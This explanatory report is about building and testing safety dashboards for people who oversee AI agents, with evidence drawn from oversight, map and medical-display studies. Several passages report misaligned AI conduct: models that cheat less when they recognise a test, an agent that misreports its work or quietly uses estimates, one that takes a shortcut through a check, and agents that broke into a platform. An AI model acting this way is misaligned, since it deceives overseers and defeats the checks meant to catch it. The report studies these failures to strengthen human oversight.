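*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.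 It also used the one environment where the change seemed likely to be most revealing, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* examines long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. In a further experiment, telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose improved their results substantially, while telling them an incorrect one made the results substantially worse.

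These findings may be consistent, because the line in peralice's experiment mentioned agent behaviour, which gave the model a strong clue about the purpose of the test. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies also used different models and tasks. Either way, a designer can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every failure rate, because the true rate could be higher or lower than the charted one.

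Charting how often a model recognises a test doesn't show how that recognition affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Someone reading "test awareness: 43%" on a dashboard could mistake it for a rate of cheating or for the share of results to throw away.

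### Putting the limits beside the number

A chart can show these limits in a few short lines next to the result. Here is an invented example for the agent that deleted no files.

| Line on the chart | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | 0 of 300 runs deleted files without permission |
| Interval | 0% to 1%, allowing for chance only |
| What the team tested | 300 different coding tasks, one run each, on the model version of 12 November |
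| Test awareness | The model mentioned a test in 129 runs |
| Same behaviour in real use | Not measured |

The fourth line lets readers check how much the result depends on the runs in which the model mentioned a test. Excluding those runs leaves 171 and raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.7%. This check is rough because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The version tested matters because a company may train and use a model for months before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development. An overseer watching an early version needs to know whether the reassuring score beside its name came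 from a different version.

The last line is probably the most useful once a team can fill it in. OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and a dashboard could plot the test rate and the real-use rate as two dots on one axis, each with its own interval. The distance between the dots would show how far to trust the test. Until a team has the real-use rate, it can label the space "not measured" so that nobody assumes the two rates agree. No experiment seems to have checked whether overseers would understand such a chart or take any notice of the extra lines.

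An outside review could add another line to the chart. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The study is due to begin in early December 2026. Transluce will control its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though many of the company's overseers have to watch those models.

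### One grade for a company or a model

Some organisations reduce many results to a single grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a safety index of AI companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, but that the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats. A reader who saw only the ranking could wrongly conclude that the experts considered the top company safe.

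There is still a good case for such grades. A customer or legislator is unlikely to read nine companies' safety policies, and an imperfect comparison by experts may be better than the companies' own publicity. A public ranking may also give companies a reason to improve. But whoever chooses how to combine the results also decides which weaknesses a company can offset with strengths elsewhere.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of models that shows both the benefit and the drawback of combining results. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

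Suppose a total score counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 60) / 3 = 83.3. A model with rates of 80% and 90% would get the same score, although it would comply with four times as many harmful requests. A chart with both rates next to the total would make the difference obvious.

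The index also covers less than its name might suggest, because it focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves bias, manipulation, privacy and malicious tool calls for later versions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without separate safety filters. This is a reasonable way to simulate what a determined person could do with each model, but a difference between two scores may partly reflect a company's filters.

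A grade like this could help a company choose a model, particularly if the page also shows the separate rates and the weakest area. But if an alert screen showed a high safety score, a tired responder might conclude that a real alert was false.

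## Do trained overseers of AI read displays better than the public reads maps?

The main objection to basing AI dashboards on map research is that trained overseers use the same screen every shift and may stop making the mistakes people make when they first see a map. A professional forecaster who draws hurricane cones presumably doesn't think a wide cone means a big storm.

Practice corrects a mistake only when people find out about it, and an overseer who wrongly skips a session because its pale colour on the display made it look harmless may never learn of the mistake. Daily use could therefore make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

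### Medical students and artery images

Experts can prefer a display that works badly for them. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) interviewed ten doctors and medical researchers about images that use colour to show how hard blood rubs against the artery wall. Low friction matters most because it encourages the kind of plaque that can rupture and cause a heart attack. Nine of them preferred rainbow colours, partly because they were used to them.

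The researchers then tested 21 Harvard medical students, who had to mark every area of low friction on six images. Three were flat diagrams of the arteries and three were 3D models that the students could rotate. One group saw rainbow colours, while the other saw a diverging scale from red to black, with its midpoint near the boundary between low and normal friction.

Students found about 47% more of the areas on the flat diagrams with the red-black scale than with the other scale, and 82% more on the 3D models. Across both colour scales, they found 77% of the areas on the flat diagrams and 56% on the 3D models. If the two groups were about the same size, these figures imply the following results.

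| Image | Rainbow scale | Red-black scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flat diagram | about 62% found | about 92% found |
| 3D model | about 40% found | about 72% found |

Students with rainbow colours finished the flat diagrams in 47 seconds on average, compared with 65 for the other group, but they left more areas unmarked. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own performance, so the students with rainbow colours apparently did not realise how much they were missing.

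The students did worse with a poor colour scale even though they knew anatomy. Years of practice might have prevented this, since they were new to these images and the session lasted only about 40 minutes. However, their accuracy did not improve significantly over the six images. The red-black scale also suited this task unusually well, because its colours changed at the value the students had to use as a cutoff. A rainbow scale with a boundary marked at that value might have done better than the one tested.

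### Ecologists and logarithmic graphs

Professional ecologists have had much longer to get used to logarithmic axes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found at least one such axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. They then randomly assigned members of the Ecological Society of America to interpret graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. Of the 988 respondents, 623 completed the survey. On the overall measure, 93% were right with linear axes and 56% with logarithmic ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

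In another question, respondents had to judge which of two animal populations changed more steeply with distance. To see why this is difficult, suppose there are 100 rabbits and 100 chipmunks 1 km from a forest's edge. Each time the distance doubles, the number of rabbits halves and the number of chipmunks falls to a quarter. On logarithmic axes, both populations form straight lines, and the chipmunks' line is steeper everywhere. But if we count animals lost per kilometre, the chipmunks decline faster only up to 2 km. Beyond that, the rabbits decline faster because few chipmunks are left. Most ecologists who saw the survey's logarithmic graph wrongly concluded that one population changed less steeply at every distance.

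In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, an account of the project, Menge reports that understanding did not differ by age, gender or career stage, and was unrelated to how confident people said they were about logarithms. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes. The axes ran from 1 to 100 metres, but the referee thought they went up to 10¹⁰⁰.

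The gap between the two kinds of axis was nearly as large among these ecologists as among the US residents who read COVID-19 charts, though the questions were different. Years of seeing logarithmic graphs had evidently not taught many of the ecologists how to read a slope, perhaps because nobody corrects them when they misjudge one in a journal. A short lesson did help the students in Vilnius. A safety team should therefore judge how prepared its overseers are by the teaching they have had, rather than by how many months they have used the dashboard.

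### Checking an agent's work on the web

The experiments closest to AI oversight come from Microsoft Research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and keeps a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots.

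In the first study, people had the agent do three jobs at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve.

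The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

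The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the job's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took almost nine minutes per job, compared with about six and a half for each of the others.

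Each summary came with its own set of jobs, so some of the difference may be due to some jobs being harder to check. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the plan easy to follow, but the agent can still carry out a step of a sensible plan badly.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Each mark linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four jobs with the new display and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes for each job. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

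| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much individual results vary. In the second row, people were 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation of their times, a measure of spread, was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.67, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign means people took less time with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

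The label "large" does not indicate how certain the result is. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. Only the interval for the rise in confidence is entirely above zero, and only barely. Some of the missed errors probably came from the same person, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number from different people.

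We can also calculate from the published averages that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers they saw with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from the correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. In this sample, people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display.

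Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded it as met. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain.

Participants could also open a browser and do the job themselves, and many did, which may have made the difference between the two displays look smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Several found the new display hard to learn. With a few months' practice, they might have used its links to catch more errors, or they might have come to rely on the ticks and stopped opening the links.

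### A hotline with the wrong scores

Trained staff don't always follow a number on a screen, even when it comes with an instruction. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the likelihood that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would report the family again. If the estimated risk of removal reached 18, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

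The county later discovered that a software fault had put some wrong data into the calculation, often a zero where a family had a record. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the calls that should have carried the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable calls before the tool arrived, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they often overruled it, investigating 66% of all the calls that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Investigating a wrongly labelled call wasn't necessarily an error, since the caller might have given good reasons for concern.

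Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been good, because after visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff had sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

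De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for these results. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which did not contain the faulty zeros. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were analysing past decisions and had no control over who saw a wrong score. They also don't know whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

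This may help to explain why the hotline staff did better than the participants who checked Magentic-UI. Both groups could check more than the summary, but a phone call is independent of a risk score, whereas the green ticks and the trace both came from the agent's account of its own work. An overseer who reads a monitor's summary and then its reasons has likewise looked at only one source. The agent's actual commands, or the state of the files it changed, would provide a separate check. Many overseers will also have no experience of doing the work without a monitor, because people have never reviewed thousands of agents by hand.

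### What overseers need besides a screen

Experience of doing a job by hand can also make it harder to oversee an AI that does it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists with experience of marking students' work to oversee an AI that graded it. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this approach inefficient, and many found it frustrating. One said the format of the answers had led them back into old habits.

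The participants then sketched screens that might have helped. They wanted a clear description of their role, information about where the AI was weak, work that felt worthwhile, and contact with other overseers. Two of the four groups left out buttons to accept or reject each answer, to avoid encouraging people to regrade everything. Others grouped unusual answers together or put the AI's least certain grades first. Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve design considerations but didn't test whether any of the screens helped people find more errors. An "accept" button beside every session on an AI dashboard could plausibly cause the same problem by making overseers think they have to approve each one.

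Some problems don't show up on any display. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. In one test, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used the data from one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and a dashboard would have recorded a pass. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

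Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could check a graph of the leg movements quickly because he knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. An overseer without that knowledge wouldn't know what to look for. But even an expert wouldn't notice from the graph that every label was off by one video frame, because the legs would still alternate. An agent can make this error by mixing up programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

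Passi and Singh argue that overseers need four things: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. They think developers focus too much on intervention, for example by adding a pause button that is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Giving overseers more data doesn't solve the problem either. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that would help a person recognise a failure in time to act.

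The organisation also has to decide who can stop an agent, cancel its passwords or demand that it repeat a task, and give those people enough time, training and colleagues to do the job. Otherwise overseers may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. The report draws on fieldwork and interviews, so it can't be used to estimate how much each of these conditions would improve detection. It does suggest a different explanation for some apparent reading errors. A responder who sees a serious alert and lets the agent continue may have understood the screen but lacked the authority to stop the agent.

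### Which effects probably survive training

Training should remove many mistakes about what a symbol means. A team can explain in a minute that grey sessions are unflagged but not necessarily safe, or that a range shows variation between repeated reviews. Staff who see a symbol every day will probably remember what it means. The public's misunderstandings of the hurricane cone may therefore be a poor guide to how trained overseers would read a display.

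Problems with seeing and comparing things are more likely to persist despite training. Clinical experience did not make up for badly arranged hospital charts, nor did medical knowledge make up for rainbow colours. The tests of shortened axes suggest that a distortion may mislead people even when they know about it. Training probably does not remove colour associations either, since some specialists also read blue as safe on the volcano maps.

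Experience may even strengthen the cry-wolf effect. An overseer who has closed hundreds of false alarms has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too, so training can't remove that expectation.

None of the studies here tested people who had used one colour scale at work for months, so it is unclear how that much practice affects the tendency to read darker or more opaque colours as higher values. A consistent legend might gradually weaken the bias, or the bias might return whenever the overseer is busy, as it seemed to among the volunteers who watched phone messages while reading a map. In the last Magentic-UI experiment on checking agents, half the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An overseer who hasn't seen a real problem for weeks may check much less carefully.

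## How can a team build a safety dashboard and test that it is read correctly?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to help overseers understand the systems' output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, notice unexpected behaviour, override the system and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

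The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. An AI company's own coding agents would usually fall outside both groups, so Article 14 probably won't cover most of the dashboards discussed so far.

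*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies correct interpretation as a key requirement of Article 14, but Article 14 gives no way to measure it. Developers can often show that they comply with an EU law by following a harmonised standard, a technical document written for that purpose. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems so far. That standard concerns quality management, so for now a team has to devise its own test of whether people interpret its dashboard correctly.

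*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that even the colours of a display can lead people to accept a decision too hastily. It recommends audits that check whether overseers have alert fatigue and whether they have enough time to intervene. It also cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

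That agreement rate doesn't show how well the police used the system. If its recommendations were yes or no and 95% of them were right, officers who overruled 5% could have been anywhere from 90% accurate, by overruling only correct recommendations, to 100% accurate, by correcting every error. An auditor would need to know the right answers to work out their actual accuracy.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for signs of a problem among a lot of harmless activity. The information they need has to be available, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. Checking a screen against these three requirements is a useful way to find its faults.

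### Redesigning an alert screen

In this invented example, a coding agent has been moving a customer database, and a monitor has flagged it for possibly copying records to an outside address. The monitor's four scores are 0.86 for data theft, 0.34 for unauthorised access, 0.22 for destructive action and 0.10 for bypassing safeguards. The old screen has a dark background and shows only the average of these scores, 0.38.

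| Element | Old screen | New screen | Main basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Rainbow tint, which makes this alert green | Grey for sessions that need no review, and a solid colour with a shape and a word for the rest | Tests in other fields |
| Classes | New tint every 0.1 | Colour changes at 0.50 (review) and 0.80 (page someone) | Convention |
| Alert label | "Data theft detected" | "Possible data theft: review needed" | Convention |
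| Uncertainty | "Risk index: 0.38" | "Data theft score 0.86 (pages at 0.80). 14 of 200 past alerts like this were real (7%)." | Tests in other fields |
| Coverage | Green tick and "No other threats" | "9,400 sessions examined, 3 flagged, 150 not covered. Last test alert: 13:45." | Convention |
| Order | Newest alert first | Greatest expected harm first, unless a deadline is close | Convention |

None of these six changes is based mainly on tests with people who oversee AI. The colours have the best evidence. Thompson and colleagues' 2015 volcano survey found that people read cool colours as safe, and Engeset and colleagues' 2022 surveys support adding symbols for colour-blind readers. Using grey for normal activity is a control-room convention.

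A dark background can weaken or reverse people's tendency to read darker colours as higher values. The new alert list avoids this problem by using solid markers with words instead of shades. The screen also has a small heat map of each agent's past day, which needs shades, so it stays on a light panel in both light and dark mode. If responders find the panel too bright at night, the team can test a dark version.

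The class boundaries are based on the required actions. In 2023, Schneider and colleagues found no experimental test of this rule. The new alert label follows OpenAI's documentation on what a flag means, but no experiment described here has compared the new label with the old one.

The 14 in 200 figure comes from the team's own records and has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. Showing such a low figure could encourage the cry-wolf effect, so the screen also needs to state the possible harm, for example "If real: 40,000 customer records exposed". Some people may read 0.86 as an 86% chance of theft even with "7%" beside it. The team could test a version that replaces the score with the words "above the paging threshold".

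### One index or several scores

The responder has two other alerts waiting. The next table shows three ways of sorting them. The harm column is the team's rough estimate of how bad each problem would be, on a scale where the destructive action counts as 1.

| Alert | Monitor's score | Past alerts that were real | Harm if real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | 0.95 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
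| Data theft | 0.86 | 7% | 10 | 0.7 |
| Destructive action | 0.82 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

Sorting by score would put the attempt to bypass safeguards first, although it is the least likely to be real. Sorting by the share of past alerts that were real would put the destructive action first. Sorting by that share multiplied by the harm would put data theft first, which is probably where the responder should start.

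A single index is therefore useful for ordering the queue, but the responder doesn't need to see it. Each row shows the type of problem and opens to show all four scores, in line with Clive and colleagues' 2021 advice for volcano maps. If the team has no credible estimates of harm, it can sort by deadline. Even if it has them, an alert close to its deadline should move up the list.

The TechDispatch advises against giving overseers excessive information, but Gaube and colleagues warn that hiding relevant signs makes monitoring worse. One way to address both concerns is to keep anything needed to interpret the alert, such as the legend and thresholds, permanently visible and put material needed to investigate it, such as the agent's full transcript, one click away.

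The new screen links each suspicion to the command that caused it. It has no green ticks based on the agent's own account, because such ticks may have given people false confidence during Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' 2026 experiment. That experiment comes closest to testing such a screen with people who oversee AI, but it was small, so even the decision to leave out the ticks needs testing.

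### Why guidelines are not enough

A team could follow all this advice and still build a screen that people read no better than the old one. MacPherson-Krutsky, Brand and Lindell (2020) reported this result for a hazard map in *Does updating natural hazard maps to reflect best practices increase viewer comprehension of risk?* They turned published advice into an 18-point checklist, with points such as using colours that suit the data, explaining the legend clearly, and giving probabilities as both percentages and frequencies. They used it to redesign HazVu, Oregon's online map of earthquakes, floods and other hazards. The 21 changes included new colours, simpler legend wording, and a side panel with historical photographs and explanations.

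The researchers randomly assigned 75 students at Boise State University to one of the two maps. Each student answered 13 questions with the map in view. Six questions tested basic skills, such as finding directions and measuring distances. The other seven tested whether students could use the legend and understand the hazards, for example by working out whether a building owner in Portland should expect flooding to affect the business in the next 100 years.

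Students averaged 74% on the hazard questions, with almost no difference between the maps. On the basic questions, those with the redesigned map did worse, scoring about 76% compared with 87%. Part of this gap may have been due to chance in the random assignment, because the group with the redesigned map had also done worse on a route-planning test before seeing any map. Once the researchers adjusted for those scores, the difference between the maps was no longer significant.

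MacPherson-Krutsky and colleagues suggest that the redesign didn't improve understanding of the hazards because the original map already followed many of the recommendations. They blame the lower basic scores on the software they used for the new map. The software hid the legend until someone clicked on it, and the lead researcher saw many students fail to click. The scale bar was dark grey and hard to see against the background, an aerial photograph the designers had chosen because guidelines recommended using one. The original map always showed its legend and had a tool for measuring distances.

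The study can't rule out a modest benefit. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the hazard questions runs from about 13 percentage points worse to 13 points better. The questions were also an imprecise measure, because students who did well on one did not consistently do well on the others. Still, the researchers had to watch people to discover that so many overlooked the legend, because nobody could have predicted this from the checklist.

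### Preparing the test

A good first step is to watch four or five overseers use a working version of the new screen. They can describe what they are looking at and what they think it means, and the team can fix any obvious problems before starting a larger experiment.

The experiment needs realistic cases with known answers. Settled investigations are a good source, and staged incidents can supply problems that are rare in the records. The cases should include harmless sessions that look alarming and real problems that look routine. Someone who didn't design the screen should choose the cases, and participants shouldn't have seen them before.

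The team then randomly assigns overseers to the old or the new screen. Everyone sees the same cases and decides whether to clear each alert or pause the agent. The test should include the usual time limit and some interruptions, since Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that an awkward colour scale caused more errors when people also had to watch messages.

After the cases, participants answer questions on each of the five reading abilities. The table gives examples for the new screen. A critical confusion is a wrong answer that could lead to a dangerous decision.

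| Ability | Question | Correct answer | Critical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | What is this session's data theft score? | 0.86 | Any score below 0.50, which would need no review |
| Comparing two values | Which is more likely to be real, the data theft alert or the destructive action alert? | Destructive action | Data theft, because its score is higher |
| Seeing whether a threshold is crossed | A session scores 0.79. Does anyone have to review it? | Yes, by the next working day | No, it is safe |
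| Grasping uncertainty | How likely is the data theft alert to be real? | About 7%, though the true figure could be about 4% to 11% | It is certainly false |
| Choosing an action | You have one minute left and can't prove that the alert is false. What do you do? | Pause the agent | Let it run |

The team should also ask overseers what the "150 not covered" sessions mean. An overseer who answers that these sessions are safe has mistaken a lack of coverage for evidence of safety.

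The old screen doesn't show how many past alerts were real, so people using it can't answer the uncertainty question. Comparing the screens on that question would give the new one an unfair advantage. The team should therefore compare the screens by the decisions people make about the cases, and use the questions to check whether people understand the new screen.

A participant might answer the first four questions correctly and still let the agent run. A better display may not help if they are afraid to interrupt an important project. The TechDispatch warns that overseers can only use their judgement if they don't fear consequences for overriding a system, so the team should ask participants why they chose each action.

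### Counting misses and false alarms separately

The team needs to report missed problems and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide the difference. Suppose a test has 40 cases and 10 are real problems. Someone who misses four of the problems and makes no other mistakes is 90% accurate, and so is someone who catches all ten but needlessly pauses four harmless sessions.

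It also has to check whether a new screen helps people tell real problems from harmless sessions or only makes them more cautious. Signal detection theory separates these effects with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of real problems paused) − *z*(share of harmless sessions paused)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell-shaped curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling the two kinds of session apart. The next table shows invented results.

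| Screen | Real problems paused | Harmless sessions paused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| New screen, version 1 | 84% | 21% | 1.8 |
| New screen, version 2 | 84% | 10% | 2.3 |

Version 1 catches more problems only because people pause more often, whether or not there is a problem. That might be worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a needless pause, but the team could perhaps have achieved the same result by telling people to be more careful. Version 2 is a real improvement. The calculation of *d′* assumes that the signs of trouble follow a bell curve, so the team should report *d′* alongside the two percentages.

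The team should record how long each decision takes, but a screen that people read faster isn't always better, as Borkin and colleagues' 2011 study showed with rainbow colours. Participants should also rate their confidence before they learn the right answer. If they are usually confident when they miss a problem, the screen may be giving them false reassurance.

### How many people to test

If each person gave one answer, the number of people needed for each screen would be:

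*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of real problems the team expects people to catch with the first and second screens. The figure 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For an improvement from 70% to 84%, *n* is 138 for each screen, so the test needs 276 overseers in total, which few companies can spare.

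Each person can judge several cases, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, twelve answers from one person give about as much information as 5.7 answers from different people. The team would then need about 25 people for each screen, with 12 real problems per person. With 12 harmless sessions added and five minutes allowed for each case, the test would take each person about two hours.

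A smaller team can have everyone use both screens, with different cases on each and half the people starting with the new one. This removes much of the effect of differences between people, although what they learn from one screen may affect how they use the other. If only six people are available, the test can still reveal serious misunderstandings, but it can't show that the two screens work equally well.

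### Borrowing a pass mark

Designers of safety symbols have a pass mark for comprehension, but there is no agreed one for AI dashboards. The International Institute for Information Design's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* cites a draft US standard that recommends at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusions. ANSI, the American standards body, published another edition of its safety-symbol standard in 2022, so a team following that standard would need to check the current figures.

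Even familiar symbols need testing. When researchers showed workplace safety symbols to 222 industrial employees, many misidentified the signs for radiation, biological hazards and lasers, although these had been standard for years.

The pass mark should apply to each question separately. If only 25% of people correctly answer the question about pausing the agent but everyone answers the other four correctly, the average score is still 85%.

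Small samples make it hard to tell whether a screen has passed. If 22 of 25 people answer a question correctly, the result is 88%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. If none of the 25 makes a critical confusion, the true rate of critical confusions could still be as high as 11%. A team would need to test 59 people and see no critical confusions to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A smaller team can treat the first result as provisional and test new staff as they join.

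The pass mark may also be too low for some questions and too high for others. At a 5% rate of critical confusions, one responder in 20 might let a dangerous agent run, so a team could reasonably set a stricter limit. IIID acknowledges that symbols for some messages are very unlikely to reach 85%. A team can add words or training where a symbol alone doesn't work.

The wrong answers are worth keeping because the team can use them to work out what to change. IIID describes how designers reviewed people's incorrect answers about one set of safety symbols to make the next set less confusing.

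### Testing again after several weeks

The team should repeat the test after six weeks with new cases and compare misses, false alarms, time and confidence with the first results. People may do well on the first day because the screen is new and they know someone is watching. Six weeks later, they may have learned to use it better, or they may have stopped opening the evidence.

Even this second test contains far more real problems than an ordinary shift, so it can't show how carefully people check when they expect nothing to be wrong. The TechDispatch describes a partial solution from airport security, where software occasionally adds a fictional threat to an X-ray image, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. This feedback lets screeners correct mistakes they might otherwise never discover.

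A safety team could plant invented alerts in the normal queue in the same way. If 25 responders each receive one a week, the team will have 150 results after six weeks. If responders catch about 80% of them, that is enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly six percentage points. The software has to reveal that an alert is invented as soon as someone responds, and a real emergency must always take priority. Too many invented alerts would make problems seem more common than they are, and responders might start to dismiss real alerts as drills.

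### What people prefer

The team should also ask overseers which screen they prefer, but only after the performance tests, and should report the answers separately. In Borkin and colleagues' study, most of the medical experts preferred the colours that made students miss more disease. Self-rated ability can also be a poor guide to performance. In MacPherson-Krutsky and colleagues' study, students who rated their spatial skills highly did not score significantly better on the map questions.

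Preferences still provide some useful information. In the test of workplace symbols, the version that most people identified correctly was usually also the most popular. People who dislike a screen may build their own spreadsheets or stop looking at it. ISO (2014), the international standard for testing graphical symbols, includes a method for finding the most comprehensible version of a symbol. A dashboard team can likewise choose the screen that people understand best, and use popularity to choose between screens that perform about equally well.
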